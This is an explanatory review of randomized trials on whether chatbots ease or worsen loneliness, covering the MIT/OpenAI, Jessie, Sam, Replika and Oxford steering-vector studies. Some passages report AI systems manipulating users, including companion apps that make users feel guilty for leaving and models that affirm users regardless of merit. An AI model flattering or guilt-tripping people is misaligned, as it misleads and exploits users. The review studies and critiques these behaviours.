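In an invented example, 300 people use text and 300 use voice, and all start with a loneliness score of 2 on a scale from 1 to 4. In each group, 100 people have a bad month for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT and finish at 3, while the other 200 stay at 2. Neither mode affects anyone's loneliness. Talking aloud appeals to people who are having a bad month, so all 100 of them use ChatGPT for a long time with voice, compared with 50 with text. Among the other 200 in each group, 100 use it for a long time with voice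 and 50 with text.

| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Short daily use | 200 people, average 2.25 | 100 people, average 2.00 |
| Long daily use | 100 people, average 2.50 | 200 people, average 2.50 |
| Everyone | 300 people, average 2.33 | 300 people, average 2.33 |

Among light users, voice appears to protect against loneliness, but among heavy users the advantage disappears. Fang and colleagues described this pattern in March, and here it arises even though voice has no effect. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not help, since everyone started at 2. The bottom row shows the correct result because it compares the groups as they were randomly assigned.

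It is impossible to tell from the March results whether something like this happened in the trial, but the possibility is a good reason to prefer the October version, which first reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effects. It still includes the finding about heavy users, but makes the important addition that these participants used the chatbot more "voluntarily". The title now says "a longitudinal controlled study" instead of "a longitudinal randomized controlled study", although the experiment was randomized and the abstract still describes it that way.

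The press had covered the March version long before October. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier". Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* made a stronger claim in its subheading, that higher use "translates to" higher loneliness. The Japan Times (2025) wrote more carefully that higher use "may correspond with" loneliness and less time spent socializing. Even that wording doesn't tell readers whether the higher use or the loneliness came first, and few would guess that the experiment had randomized something other than the amount of use.

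According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the researchers, warned against concluding that more use would necessarily have bad consequences. The study had not controlled how long people used the chatbot and had no comparison group without one. The headline of MIT Media Lab's *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier* suggests an effect, but according to the article, nobody knows whether the chatbot causes loneliness or lonely people seek it out.

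### Which people fared worse

The trial also gives some idea of who might be at risk. In the March analysis, people with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached to others were lonelier at the end of the month. Women ended with somewhat less social contact than men. People whose chatbot spoke in a voice of the other gender finished lonelier and more dependent on it. That last result could easily be a fluke, because the researchers examined many traits and outcomes in these exploratory analyses.

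In both versions, people who trusted the chatbot more also depended on it more. The October paper adds social attraction, roughly the sense that the chatbot could be a friend, and links both trust and attraction to problematic use. These links are hard to interpret because people form their opinion of a chatbot while using it. Trust may lead someone to depend on a chatbot, but a person who already depends on it also has good reason to see it as trustworthy.

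A tendency to become attached is more promising as a warning sign because a developer or clinician could in principle ask about it before a person's first conversation with a chatbot. But people who become strongly attached to others may be prone to loneliness with or without ChatGPT. To find out whether chatbots are worse for them than for other people, researchers would have to give a chatbot to only some of them.

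## Trials that compare a chatbot with a stranger, a game or a diary

Trials that compare a chatbot with something else seem to conflict on whether it eases loneliness, mostly because their comparison groups did different things and because they measured loneliness at different times. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a chatbot eased loneliness about as much as a human stranger did. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues found that only the stranger helped. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano found that three weeks with a chatbot made no difference to loneliness.

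### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot, a stranger or nobody

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to spend 15 minutes on one of several activities. Some chatted with Jessie, a companion chatbot the researchers built on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Others chatted with another participant, watched whatever they liked on YouTube, or sat alone with their thoughts, without devices or pets. Everyone answered three questions from the UCLA loneliness scale before and after the activity, and their answers were scored out of 100.

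The table gives the average scores. The chatbot's advantage is how much further loneliness fell in the chatbot group than in the group on that row. The margins of error are rough calculations from the published test statistics.

| How people spent 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Chatbot's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with Jessie (54 people) | 33.5 | 26.8 | |
| Chatting with a stranger (46) | 38.4 | 31.3 | −0.4 ± 6.6 |
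| Watching YouTube (37) | 31.9 | 28.8 | 3.7 ± 4.7 |
| Sitting alone (58) | 41.2 | 46.1 | 11.7 ± 4.8 |

The chatbot group did the same thing in every comparison, but its advantage ranges from zero to nearly 12 points. About five of those 12 points are there because sitting alone made people lonelier.

The margins of error also weaken two of the claims in the abstract. The difference between the chatbot and YouTube on this score could easily be due to chance, although the abstract ranks the chatbot higher. Loneliness fell significantly in the chatbot group, and the fall in the YouTube group narrowly missed significance, but that doesn't show that the two groups differed. The abstract also puts the chatbot on a par with another person, but the data are consistent with either one being better by six or seven points, which is as much as loneliness fell.

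The groups were small partly because De Freitas and colleagues excluded about half of their 601 recruits, most of them for misreporting the order of the questions. Including them did not change the pattern. Another group talked to a chatbot posing as a human, and loneliness fell by about ten points among the 32 people who believed it was human. But the researchers excluded the 63% who did not believe it, and people who are easily convinced may differ from others in ways that also affect their loneliness.

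A larger experiment gives better evidence of relief. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,381 people talk for 15 minutes to one of three chatbots. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant whose instructions ruled out personal interaction. It did not change with a basic chatbot that helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. The companion's advantage was 0.38 SD over the assistant and 0.50 SD over the basic chatbot. All three ran on GPT-4, so the difference must come from the instructions and the presentation. ChatGPT is much friendlier than the assistant in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that general-purpose assistants give little relief.

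Asking people about loneliness just before a friendly chat may hint at the answer the researchers hope for. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which 713 people answered the questions only after chatting. Those who had talked to the companion scored 11 points lower on loneliness (0.40 SD) than those who had talked to the basic chatbot. Questions asked before the chat cannot explain this difference, though some participants may still have guessed the study's purpose.

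### A week of daily sessions

To find out whether the relief persists, De Freitas and colleagues had one group talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week. This version ran on GPT-4 and could remember earlier conversations. Chatbot users rated their loneliness before and after each session, while a control group rated theirs once a day and did nothing else. The main analysis covers the 314 chatbot users and 362 controls who completed all seven days.

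The chatbot users' loneliness fell during their sessions on each of the seven days, from an average of 36.6 to 30.7 (0.20 SD). After the sessions, they were about five points less lonely than the control group, though the difference was not statistically significant on three of the days.

This relief apparently did not last until the next day's session. If it had, chatbot users should have started their sessions less lonely than the control group. The users averaged 36.6 before their sessions, while the control group averaged roughly 36 for the week, an estimate made by adding the gap of about five points to the users' post-session score of 30.7.

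The control group also became less lonely, by about 1.4 points a day. Its total drop over the week was more than eight points, larger than the drop chatbot users got from a session, although the control group only answered questions for under two minutes a day. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. People also tend to report less distress when they repeat a questionnaire, which may have contributed. Without a control group, researchers would probably have credited the chatbot with the whole decline in its users' loneliness. The average changes in the MIT and OpenAI trial are hard to interpret for the same reason.

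More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than out of the control group (14%), so those who disliked Jessie may be missing from the averages. The results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

The claims became more modest over time. The 2024 working paper reported that a companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". The abstract of the published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026), refers to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, adds that the benefits did not build up across sessions and calls them "acute rather than durable relief".

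### Two weeks of texting a fellow student

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, including Folk and Dunn, who also worked on the year-long loneliness survey, ran a longer trial comparing a chatbot with a person. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when students are often far from old friends and have not yet made new ones. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes the three conditions, all run on the messaging app Discord. Some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks. Others texted Sam, a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote a one-sentence diary entry each day.

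Everyone completed the UCLA scale before the study and again on day 15. Loneliness had fallen by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the drop in the human group was statistically significant. Students with a human partner also felt less isolated at the end than those who kept a diary.

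Converting these percentages into standard deviations takes some guesswork. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the average student rarely felt severely isolated at the start. "Rarely" scores 2 out of 4 on the UCLA scale, so the extra seven percentage points come to about 0.14 points per question. Russell's SD for American students works out to just under half a point per question. The advantage of a human partner over Sam or the diary would then be around 0.3 SD. This is about as large as the relief people got from a single session with Jessie, but these students reported how they felt the day after the texting ended. With about 100 students per group, a small benefit from Sam could have gone undetected.

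Students did report less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary. Sam's messages also expressed more empathy than the human partners' did. Students expressed much less empathy toward Sam than toward a human partner, although they sent about as many messages, eight to ten a day.

Li's explanation is that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. This fits the chat logs, but it remains a guess because the researchers did not randomize how much support students gave. A developer could act on this explanation by having a chatbot pretend to need care. De Freitas gives a reason to be wary of that, describing companion apps that already do something similar by making users feel guilty when they try to leave.

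A simpler explanation is that the fellow student could become a friend. Petrova reports that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end. The Discord rooms stayed open for another week, and according to a summary by Metko, the share of students who kept writing was more than twice as high with a human partner as with Sam. A fellow student can also suggest a study group or lunch. Some of the drop in loneliness may therefore reflect the prospect of a friendship more than the texts.

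De Freitas objects that the human pairs had briefly met in person before they began texting, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The meeting is the more serious problem, because two people who have seen each other and know they share a campus aren't quite strangers. Pairs who met only online might have gained less. Memory seems less likely to explain the result, because Jessie could remember earlier conversations in the week-long study and its users still came back each day as lonely as the control group.

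### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested a commercial companion over a slightly longer period. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play *New York Times* word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Like chatting with Replika, the games involve typing words into an app alone, but without anything resembling company. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof and did their task an average of 6.6 days a week. The analysis covers the 155 who finished, split almost evenly between the groups.

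The groups did not differ significantly on the full UCLA loneliness scale or on the Social Health Scale, an 18-item questionnaire about matters such as belonging, support in a crisis, and satisfaction with friends, relatives and partners. So there was no sign that Replika made people's relationships better or worse. With fewer than 80 people per group, this is good evidence only against large effects.

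The groups did differ on one measure: Replika users had a stronger desire for someone to talk to, support or company "right now". On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.95 on day 7, compared with 1.46 among the word-game players. The gap was about the same on day 14 but was no longer significant by day 21. If chatbots satisfied people's desire for company, one would expect the opposite. It is unclear whether the result is good or bad, because wanting company might lead someone to phone a friend or might simply be unpleasant. It could also be a fluke, given how many comparisons the researchers made.

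Guingrich and Graziano also checked whether Replika was habit-forming. Four weeks after the study, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Among the word-game players, 40 (62%) had kept playing after the study ended, while 14 (22%) of the Replika users had kept using it. At the time of the survey, 26 people were still playing and six were still using Replika.

This is reassuring about the average recruit, who had signed up for a paid study and had not gone looking for a companion. But Wordle, which offers one new puzzle a day, became a daily habit for millions of people, so a product can be less habit-forming than Wordle and still be quite habit-forming. Six people out of 65 is a small share, but a similar share of a popular app's users would be a large number of people.

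### Why the anthropomorphism result is weaker evidence

Guingrich and Graziano put more emphasis on their finding about anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or consciousness, to something that isn't human. Participants who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had affected their social lives more.

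The researchers combined these links in a mediation analysis, which multiplies the coefficients of successive steps, as the path model of Character.AI users does. A one-point higher desire for company was associated with 0.54 points more anthropomorphism, and each additional point of anthropomorphism with 0.30 points more reported social impact. The indirect association between desire for company and social impact is therefore 0.54 × 0.30, or about 0.16, more than half of the total association of 0.29.

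Random assignment to Replika does not support this result, because it did not determine who wanted company or who saw a mind in the chatbot. The analysis amounts to a survey of the 78 people in the Replika group, with all the difficulties of self-selection. De Freitas and colleagues' account of why companions relieve loneliness has a similar weakness. They found that feeling heard explained most of the companion's advantage over the assistant, but they had randomized only which chatbot people used.

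The measure of social impact is also a problem. Participants rated how harmful or helpful Replika had been for their social interactions and for their relationships with family and friends, from 1 to 7. They therefore had to judge for themselves what had caused a change in their lives, which a control group makes unnecessary. For the mediation analysis, Guingrich and Graziano counted only how far each answer was from the neutral 4, so someone who found Replika moderately harmful (2) got the same score as someone who found it moderately helpful (6).

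Some of the word-game players attributed human qualities to the games, perhaps because they thought of them as opponents, and these players also reported more effect on their social lives. The link was as strong as in the Replika group, at 0.31 points. Seeing a crossword as humanlike is unlikely to change how someone gets on with their family. The link more likely arises because some people give higher ratings to everything, or because people who enjoy an activity credit it with all sorts of good qualities.

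Anthropomorphism was not related to scores on the Social Health Scale, where people don't have to credit or blame the chatbot. People who saw Replika as humanlike and reported an effect mostly said it was a good one. By day 21, the rank correlation between anthropomorphism and a reported helpful effect was 0.71. The abstract's closing remark that the finding "may be cause for concern" therefore goes beyond the data. Testing that concern would require varying how humanlike the chatbot seems and then measuring people's relationships without mentioning the chatbot.

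### Relief, lasting loneliness and relationships

De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt at that moment, within minutes of a conversation, while Li's team and Guingrich and Graziano asked about loneliness in general, after two or three weeks. A person can feel less lonely right after a conversation and still give the same answer as before when asked how often they lack companionship.

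The diary shows this most clearly because it was a comparison over both periods. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's summary of a talk De Freitas gave there, reports that his chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling did immediately after use. After two weeks, Sam did no better than writing a single sentence a day. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better if researchers ask right after the interaction, and compared this to the pleasure of eating candy. The comparison suggests that too much use is harmful, but her trial provides no evidence of that, since students who used Sam did not become lonelier.

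A chatbot can appear to have a lasting benefit because the trial used a weak comparison. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students given a wellness-oriented companion chatbot became less lonely, and felt more connected to their university, than students given nothing. The chatbot may well have caused this, but so might the daily routine, the attention from researchers or the wellness advice. Giving the other students a diary or a word game would have controlled for at least the routine.

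There is less evidence about relationships. Guingrich and Graziano found no change on a questionnaire that covers satisfaction with friends and family. In Li's trial, some students exchanged contact details, which shows only that they wanted to stay in touch. Neither result shows whether people saw more or less of the friends they already had.

### People who have no stranger to text

One objection to Li's trial is that lonely people rarely have a stranger willing to write to them. The researchers found the partners, introduced them and told them to write every day. Without that arrangement, a widower awake at two in the morning can talk to a chatbot, watch television or do nothing. The chatbot might still be his best option, even if it helps less than a daily pen pal would.

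The objection is sound for him, but it does not hold for everyone. A university could easily pair up its new students, so a fellow student is the right comparison there. The objection also supports chatbots less than it might seem to, because even compared with the diary, Sam made no detectable difference to loneliness after two weeks. Its remaining benefits are the improvement in mood and, if Jessie is any guide, some relief on the night itself, both of which are worth having.

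People may also overestimate how unwilling strangers are to talk. De Freitas and colleagues cite experiments in which people avoided deep conversations with others they did not know well because they underestimated how interested the others would be. Organizations can also provide people to talk to. In another study they cite, trained callers phoned people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week, and loneliness fell over four weeks. These calls cost more than a chatbot and aren't available at every hour, but they are a realistic alternative for someone who lives alone.

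Chatbots may do more for people who are lonelier than Li's students. Dunn, the senior researcher on that trial, notes that students have many chances to meet people and that a chatbot companion might be more valuable to isolated older adults. Sasin reports that the lonelier participants in De Freitas's experiments gained the most. But unusually high loneliness scores tend to fall when measured again, with or without a chatbot, so researchers would need to compare the lonelier chatbot users with equally lonely people in the control group.

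Trials among older people are too few and too small to show whether conversational agents reduce loneliness. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomized trials with 190 participants and estimated a reduction in loneliness of 0.67 SD. The confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a large harm. *Digital bridges to social connection* pooled two studies of chatbot-based robots, one in long-term care and one among younger people with mental health problems. It estimated that the robots reduced loneliness by 0.08 SD compared with no treatment, with an interval from a reduction of 0.64 to an increase of 0.48. Robotic pets, which do not converse, did better in the same review.

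A University of Nebraska-Lincoln study gave an Amazon Echo, a voice assistant, to 34 people over 50 who lived alone. Their loneliness fell slightly over three months (Bennett, 2026, *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*). Everyone received an Echo, so their loneliness might have fallen without it. The fall was larger among people whose device had a screen. One of them used his to video-call a niece he had not seen for a long time, so for him, at least some of the benefit came from contact with another person.

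## The trial that varied how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship

The trials with Jessie, Sam and Replika compared a chatbot with something else, so they provide little evidence about which qualities of a chatbot matter. Companies choose whether to build a chatbot that jokes, sympathizes and talks about its feelings, or one that sticks to the task. Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested the effects of this choice in their trial of 2,028 British adults. The chatbots that sought a relationship left people sadder when the conversations ended and keener on AI companionship in future. They made no detectable difference to people's social health, a score that combined loneliness with social contact.

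### Changing a chatbot's warmth from the inside

Developers can make a chatbot warmer by giving it written instructions. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents that text as long lists of numbers, the model's internal activity. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Researchers add it to the activity in one layer, which shifts the model's replies toward some trait:

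steered activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ is the dose. The researchers add the whole vector at +1, subtract it at −1, and leave the model unchanged at 0. They steered Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download and alter.

To find the vector, the researchers had language models write thousands of test cases, each pairing a prompt with two chatbot replies. The first was written to build a relationship, for instance by expressing emotion, claiming personal experiences or showing investment in the user. The second stayed impersonal. A training procedure then adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely.

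*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that some traits are harder to steer than others, so it was worth checking that this vector worked. Kirk and colleagues tested it with 297 people. Participants rated the chatbot as steadily warmer and more personal as λ increased, while their ratings of its coherence hardly changed.

Steered chatbots also keep their level of relationship-seeking better than instructed ones when users ask them to change. In simulated conversations, a request to be less friendly lowered the instructed chatbots' relationship-seeking by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered ones changed by less than a quarter of a point. However, that test used steering strengths of ±1.5, and the trial went no further than ±1. The unsteered model changed as easily as the instructed ones, so the main comparisons exclude it and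 compare the two warm versions (+0.5 and +1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1).

The vector that made the chatbot warmer also made it much more sycophantic, so some effects that seem to come from warmth could come from flattery.

### Twenty conversations or one

Each weekday conversation lasted five to ten minutes. The researchers randomized the chatbot's version, the topic (personal matters or British policy), and whether the chatbot could remember previous conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 (91%) reached the end of the trial. Dropout did not differ detectably between conditions, which matters because a cold chatbot might have driven away the people who most disliked it.

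In a second study, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single session with one of the versions. The researchers surveyed them again about a month later, and 1,303 replied.

### How people's ratings changed

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points as people got used to both. About half of the change came from the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or about three points over the month. The rest came from the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session.

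The table gives the warm versions' average lead on the main ratings.

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions' lead | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 5.4 | Lead shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Likeable | 7.4 | Lead shrank |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for warm ones |
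| More like a friend than a tool | 14.5 | No clear change |

First impressions therefore overstate how much people will prefer a warm chatbot later on, which is a problem for developers who train models on ratings of single conversations. The warm versions kept their lead, though, so a developer who chose one based on first-session ratings would still have picked the version that people found more engaging a month later.

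People's mood was about three points more positive after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, but this benefit also shrank over the month. De Freitas and colleagues likewise found relief that was gone by the next day's session.

Memory made little difference to most outcomes, although 84% of the people whose chatbot had memory noticed it. This is another reason to doubt that poor memory explains Sam's weak results.

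### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between "wanting", the pull toward a drug or other reward, and "liking", the pleasure of having it. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review their 1993 theory that the brain's dopamine systems produce wanting but not liking. According to the theory, repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive in vulnerable people without increasing the pleasure they get from the drug. A smoker may therefore crave cigarettes more over time without enjoying them more.

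The chatbot trial measured liking by how likeable and engaging participants rated the AI, and wanting by how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement with that statement rose by about two points a week on average. The estimates imply a rise of roughly 2.5 points a week at the warmest setting and 1.3 at the coldest. Liking for the warm chatbots declined while sadness about the conversations ending grew, which the researchers interpret as an early sign of the split between liking and wanting that the theory describes.

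The sadness question only loosely fits the theory. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that wanting, in Robinson and Berridge's sense, can be unconscious, and people can't report unconscious wanting on a questionnaire. People can also be sad that something is over without craving more of it, as at the end of a holiday.

Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when the conversations were over for good, along with a paid study that 93% of participants had enjoyed. The end of the study may well explain much of the rise that all versions shared, but it cannot explain why sadness rose faster with the warm versions, because the study ended for everybody.

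Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that fading excitement and growing attachment also describe a good marriage. They argue that the chatbot differs because people felt less understood by it as the weeks went by. That decline did occur, but people with a warm chatbot still felt considerably more understood than those with a cold one, by ten points on average.

At the end of the month, the researchers asked how likely people were to seek out AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the future, which is closer to the everyday sense of wanting. People who had used a warm version scored 5.8 points higher than those who had used a cold one, after adjusting for their answers at the start. Discussing personal topics instead of policy added 7.4 points.

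In the single-session study, neither the version nor the topic had a significant effect on this intention. The researchers conclude that the wish for AI companionship takes repeated exposure to develop. But the difference between the studies could also arise if the wish fades within a few weeks, because people in the long trial answered on the day of their last conversation, while those in the short study answered a month after theirs. The researchers also did not check whether people acted on their intentions. When Guingrich and Graziano followed up four weeks after their Replika trial, only six of 65 people were still using it.

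### The strongest effects came at a moderate dose

The steering vector let Kirk and colleagues plot people's responses against the chatbot's warmth, as pharmacologists plot a drug's effect against its dose. This is hard to do with written instructions because nobody knows how much warmer "very friendly" is than "friendly". Most of the curves rose and then fell. The chatbot set to +0.5 was the most engaging, produced the most attachment and most increased people's desire for AI companionship. The warmest version, at +1, scored lower on all three measures. Perhaps people are put off when a machine claims to have had a childhood or says it has strong feelings for them.

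With only five doses, the location of the peak is uncertain. It could lie some way to either side of +0.5.

To see where commercial products fall on this scale, the researchers gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model matched a dose of +0.27, which the researchers describe as close to the dose with the greatest impact. That description is generous, since +0.27 is about halfway between the unsteered model and +0.5. The upward trend is more persuasive than the match to a specific dose, because the match compares single replies from many different models with those of one steered model.

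### The farewell test

Self-reports of attachment may partly reflect what people think the researchers want to hear, so the researchers also tested behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. The pay was the same either way, but saying goodbye took extra time. In the month-long trial, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% in the single-session study.

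The first group was about 1.6 times as likely to say goodbye. The paper's phrase "twice as likely" describes the odds, which were 44 to 56 in one study and 28 to 72 in the other, a ratio of 2.0.

People who said goodbye had reported much more sadness than those who didn't (66 points against 36), so the choice partly reflects attachment. But on average, people said goodbye to the warm versions no more often than to the cold ones, because many said goodbye to the coldest. Kirk and colleagues suspect that these people were curious how such a formal machine would handle a farewell. That guess is reasonable, but some of those who said goodbye to a warm chatbot may have been just as curious.

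### One more person in 20

The researchers also sorted participants by how each person's liking and wanting changed, because averages don't show whether the same people both liked the chatbot less and grew sadder to leave it. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 19%. Another 13% came to like the chatbot more but not to want it more. The remaining 23% came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers treat as a signal of "dependency formation".

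The paper then converts the difference between conditions into a "number needed to harm", a measure that epidemiologists use for side effects:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

If 20 people used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more of them would show the pattern. Shares of about 26% and 21% would give this number, since 1 ÷ (0.26 − 0.21) = 20, and would fit the published odds ratio of 1.32. The equivalent number for discussing personal topics instead of policy was 28, but that result comes from a one-sided test (p = 0.037) and would have missed the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. The number was 12 for people who had both a warm chatbot and personal topics compared with people who had neither, a gap of about eight percentage points.

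The randomization supports these differences, but "harm" and "dependency" are strong words for labels that describe only the direction in which two ratings moved. If each person's ratings had drifted up or down at random, a quarter of participants would have been in the dependency group, slightly more than actually were. The number needed to harm also tells us less beyond the averages than it appears to. Liking for the warm versions fell and sadness at leaving them rose faster, so more of their users were bound to show that combination.

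Clinicians use much stricter criteria for attachment and problematic use. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that a review of 12 studies found no proof of true attachment or addiction to chatbots and robots. In classic attachment theory, distress at separation is one of four signs of attachment. The others are wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them for comfort when upset, and relying on them as a secure base from which to explore. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing despite the damage.

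Participants in this trial had little opportunity to lose control, because the researchers scheduled one short conversation per weekday and paid people to attend. Developers can use the results as evidence that warmth shifts ratings in a direction worth monitoring, but not to estimate how many users will develop a problem.

### What the null result on social health rules out

Social health, the outcome most relevant to relational capacities, did not differ detectably between people with warm and cold versions of the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues measured it with the same short UCLA and Lubben scales as the MIT and OpenAI researchers, and combined the answers mainly into a single score. After a month, the warm group scored 0.05 SD higher (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.13). Emotional health, which mostly covered depression, anxiety and general well-being, did not differ detectably either.

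Because the groups were so large, this null result limits the likely size of the effect more narrowly than the MIT and OpenAI trial or the Replika trial could. Compared with a cold chatbot, a warm one probably didn't worsen social health by more than 0.04 SD or improve it by more than 0.13 SD, at least at this level of use. If the whole difference were in loneliness, 0.13 SD would be a little over one point on the full UCLA scale.

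However, if a warm chatbot made people feel less lonely and they let some friendships lapse as a result, the two changes would partly cancel out in the combined score. Separate results for the two scales would be more useful. As in the MIT and OpenAI trial, nobody recorded how much time participants spent with other people.

An average can also hide a vulnerable minority. Lonelier and less connected participants found the chatbot less engaging than others did, yet were more interested in AI companionship afterward. The researchers ran 104 tests of whether some kinds of people reacted more strongly to the combination of a warm chatbot and personal topics, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. This is mildly reassuring, but correcting for so many tests makes modest differences easy to miss.

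The null result also doesn't show that chatbots leave social health unchanged, because everyone in the month-long trial talked to one. The single-session study comes closest to a control group, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. People willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may have more free time, or more interest in AI, than people who sign up for one session.

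Discussing personal topics left people with slightly worse emotional health than debating policy did, by 0.09 SD. That comparison was randomized, but it can't show whether the personal conversations did harm or the debates did good. The researchers therefore compared both groups with people in the single-session study. People who had debated policy for a month were 0.16 SD better off than people who had debated it once, while people who had discussed personal matters for a month were no better or worse off than people who had discussed them once. The researchers conclude that emotional conversations carry an opportunity cost, meaning that people missed a benefit they could have had from spending the time differently.

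A daily routine, regular pay or the traits of people who volunteer for a month could explain the gain in emotional health among those who argued with Llama about the health service. It would be surprising if the arguments themselves caused it. In De Freitas's week-long study, people who only answered a short daily questionnaire became markedly less lonely. If routine alone lifted everyone in the long trial by 0.16 SD, the personal conversations must have been harmful enough to cancel that gain. The data fit this explanation and the milder one equally well.

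In a smaller study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), researchers encouraged 89 people to use commercial chatbots for social and emotional conversations for five weeks, while 60 others used the internet and AI as usual. Perceived attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points among the active users. This supports the finding that such conversations build attachment, but the comparison group was small and also free to use chatbots.

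Kirk and colleagues suggest that any harm may come from heavy use crowding out healthier activities rather than from the conversations themselves. Their trial could hardly test this, because ten minutes of chatbot use a day leaves plenty of time for friends. The people who might lose that time are those who choose to talk to a chatbot for hours.

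## Experiments on flattering chatbots and users' close relationships

The steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used to make a chatbot warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to affirm users whether or not they deserve it. Warmth and flattery could affect relationships differently, since a warm adviser can still tell a man that he owes his sister an apology. Two overlapping teams, led by Myra Cheng at Stanford and Lujain Ibrahim at Oxford, have tested flattery more directly. They found that flattery changes how people see their quarrels and their friends, but parts of their results are hard to reconcile.

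### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models took the user's side. They focused on affirmation of the user, which can occur even when a chatbot contradicts what the user wrote. For example, if a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her, it both disagrees with her and flatters her.

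The researchers gave the models three sets of prompts. The first consisted of 3,027 requests for advice. The second was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all of them cases in which the forum had ruled against the writer. The third was 6,560 statements describing doubtful conduct, such as a plan to lie about having sent some documents. For the advice requests and the statements, another language model labeled the replies, and the researchers calculated

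endorsement rate = affirming replies ÷ (affirming replies + disapproving replies).

Human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of the advice requests. The models' rate was 48 higher, apparently in percentage points. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit disputes and endorsed 47% of the doubtful conduct.

The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, seems to be the average of these three numbers. Only the first is an ordinary comparison with people. The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers had picked posts that the forum condemned, and the statements had no human comparison. If the first gap is in percentage points, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the advice requests, far more than the 58% that "49% more often" would normally mean.

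The Reddit result does not by itself show a bias toward users. The models had to judge the writer either at fault or not at fault, so random answers would have cleared about half of the writers. Showing a bias would also require knowing how often the models blamed people whom the forum had cleared. The rate for advice requests leaves out replies that neither explicitly endorsed nor explicitly criticized the user, so only 885 of the 3,027 replies counted for the median model. The researchers report that under other ways of counting, the models still endorsed users far more than people did.

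These models dated from 2025 or earlier and included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, still agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark when given no special instructions.

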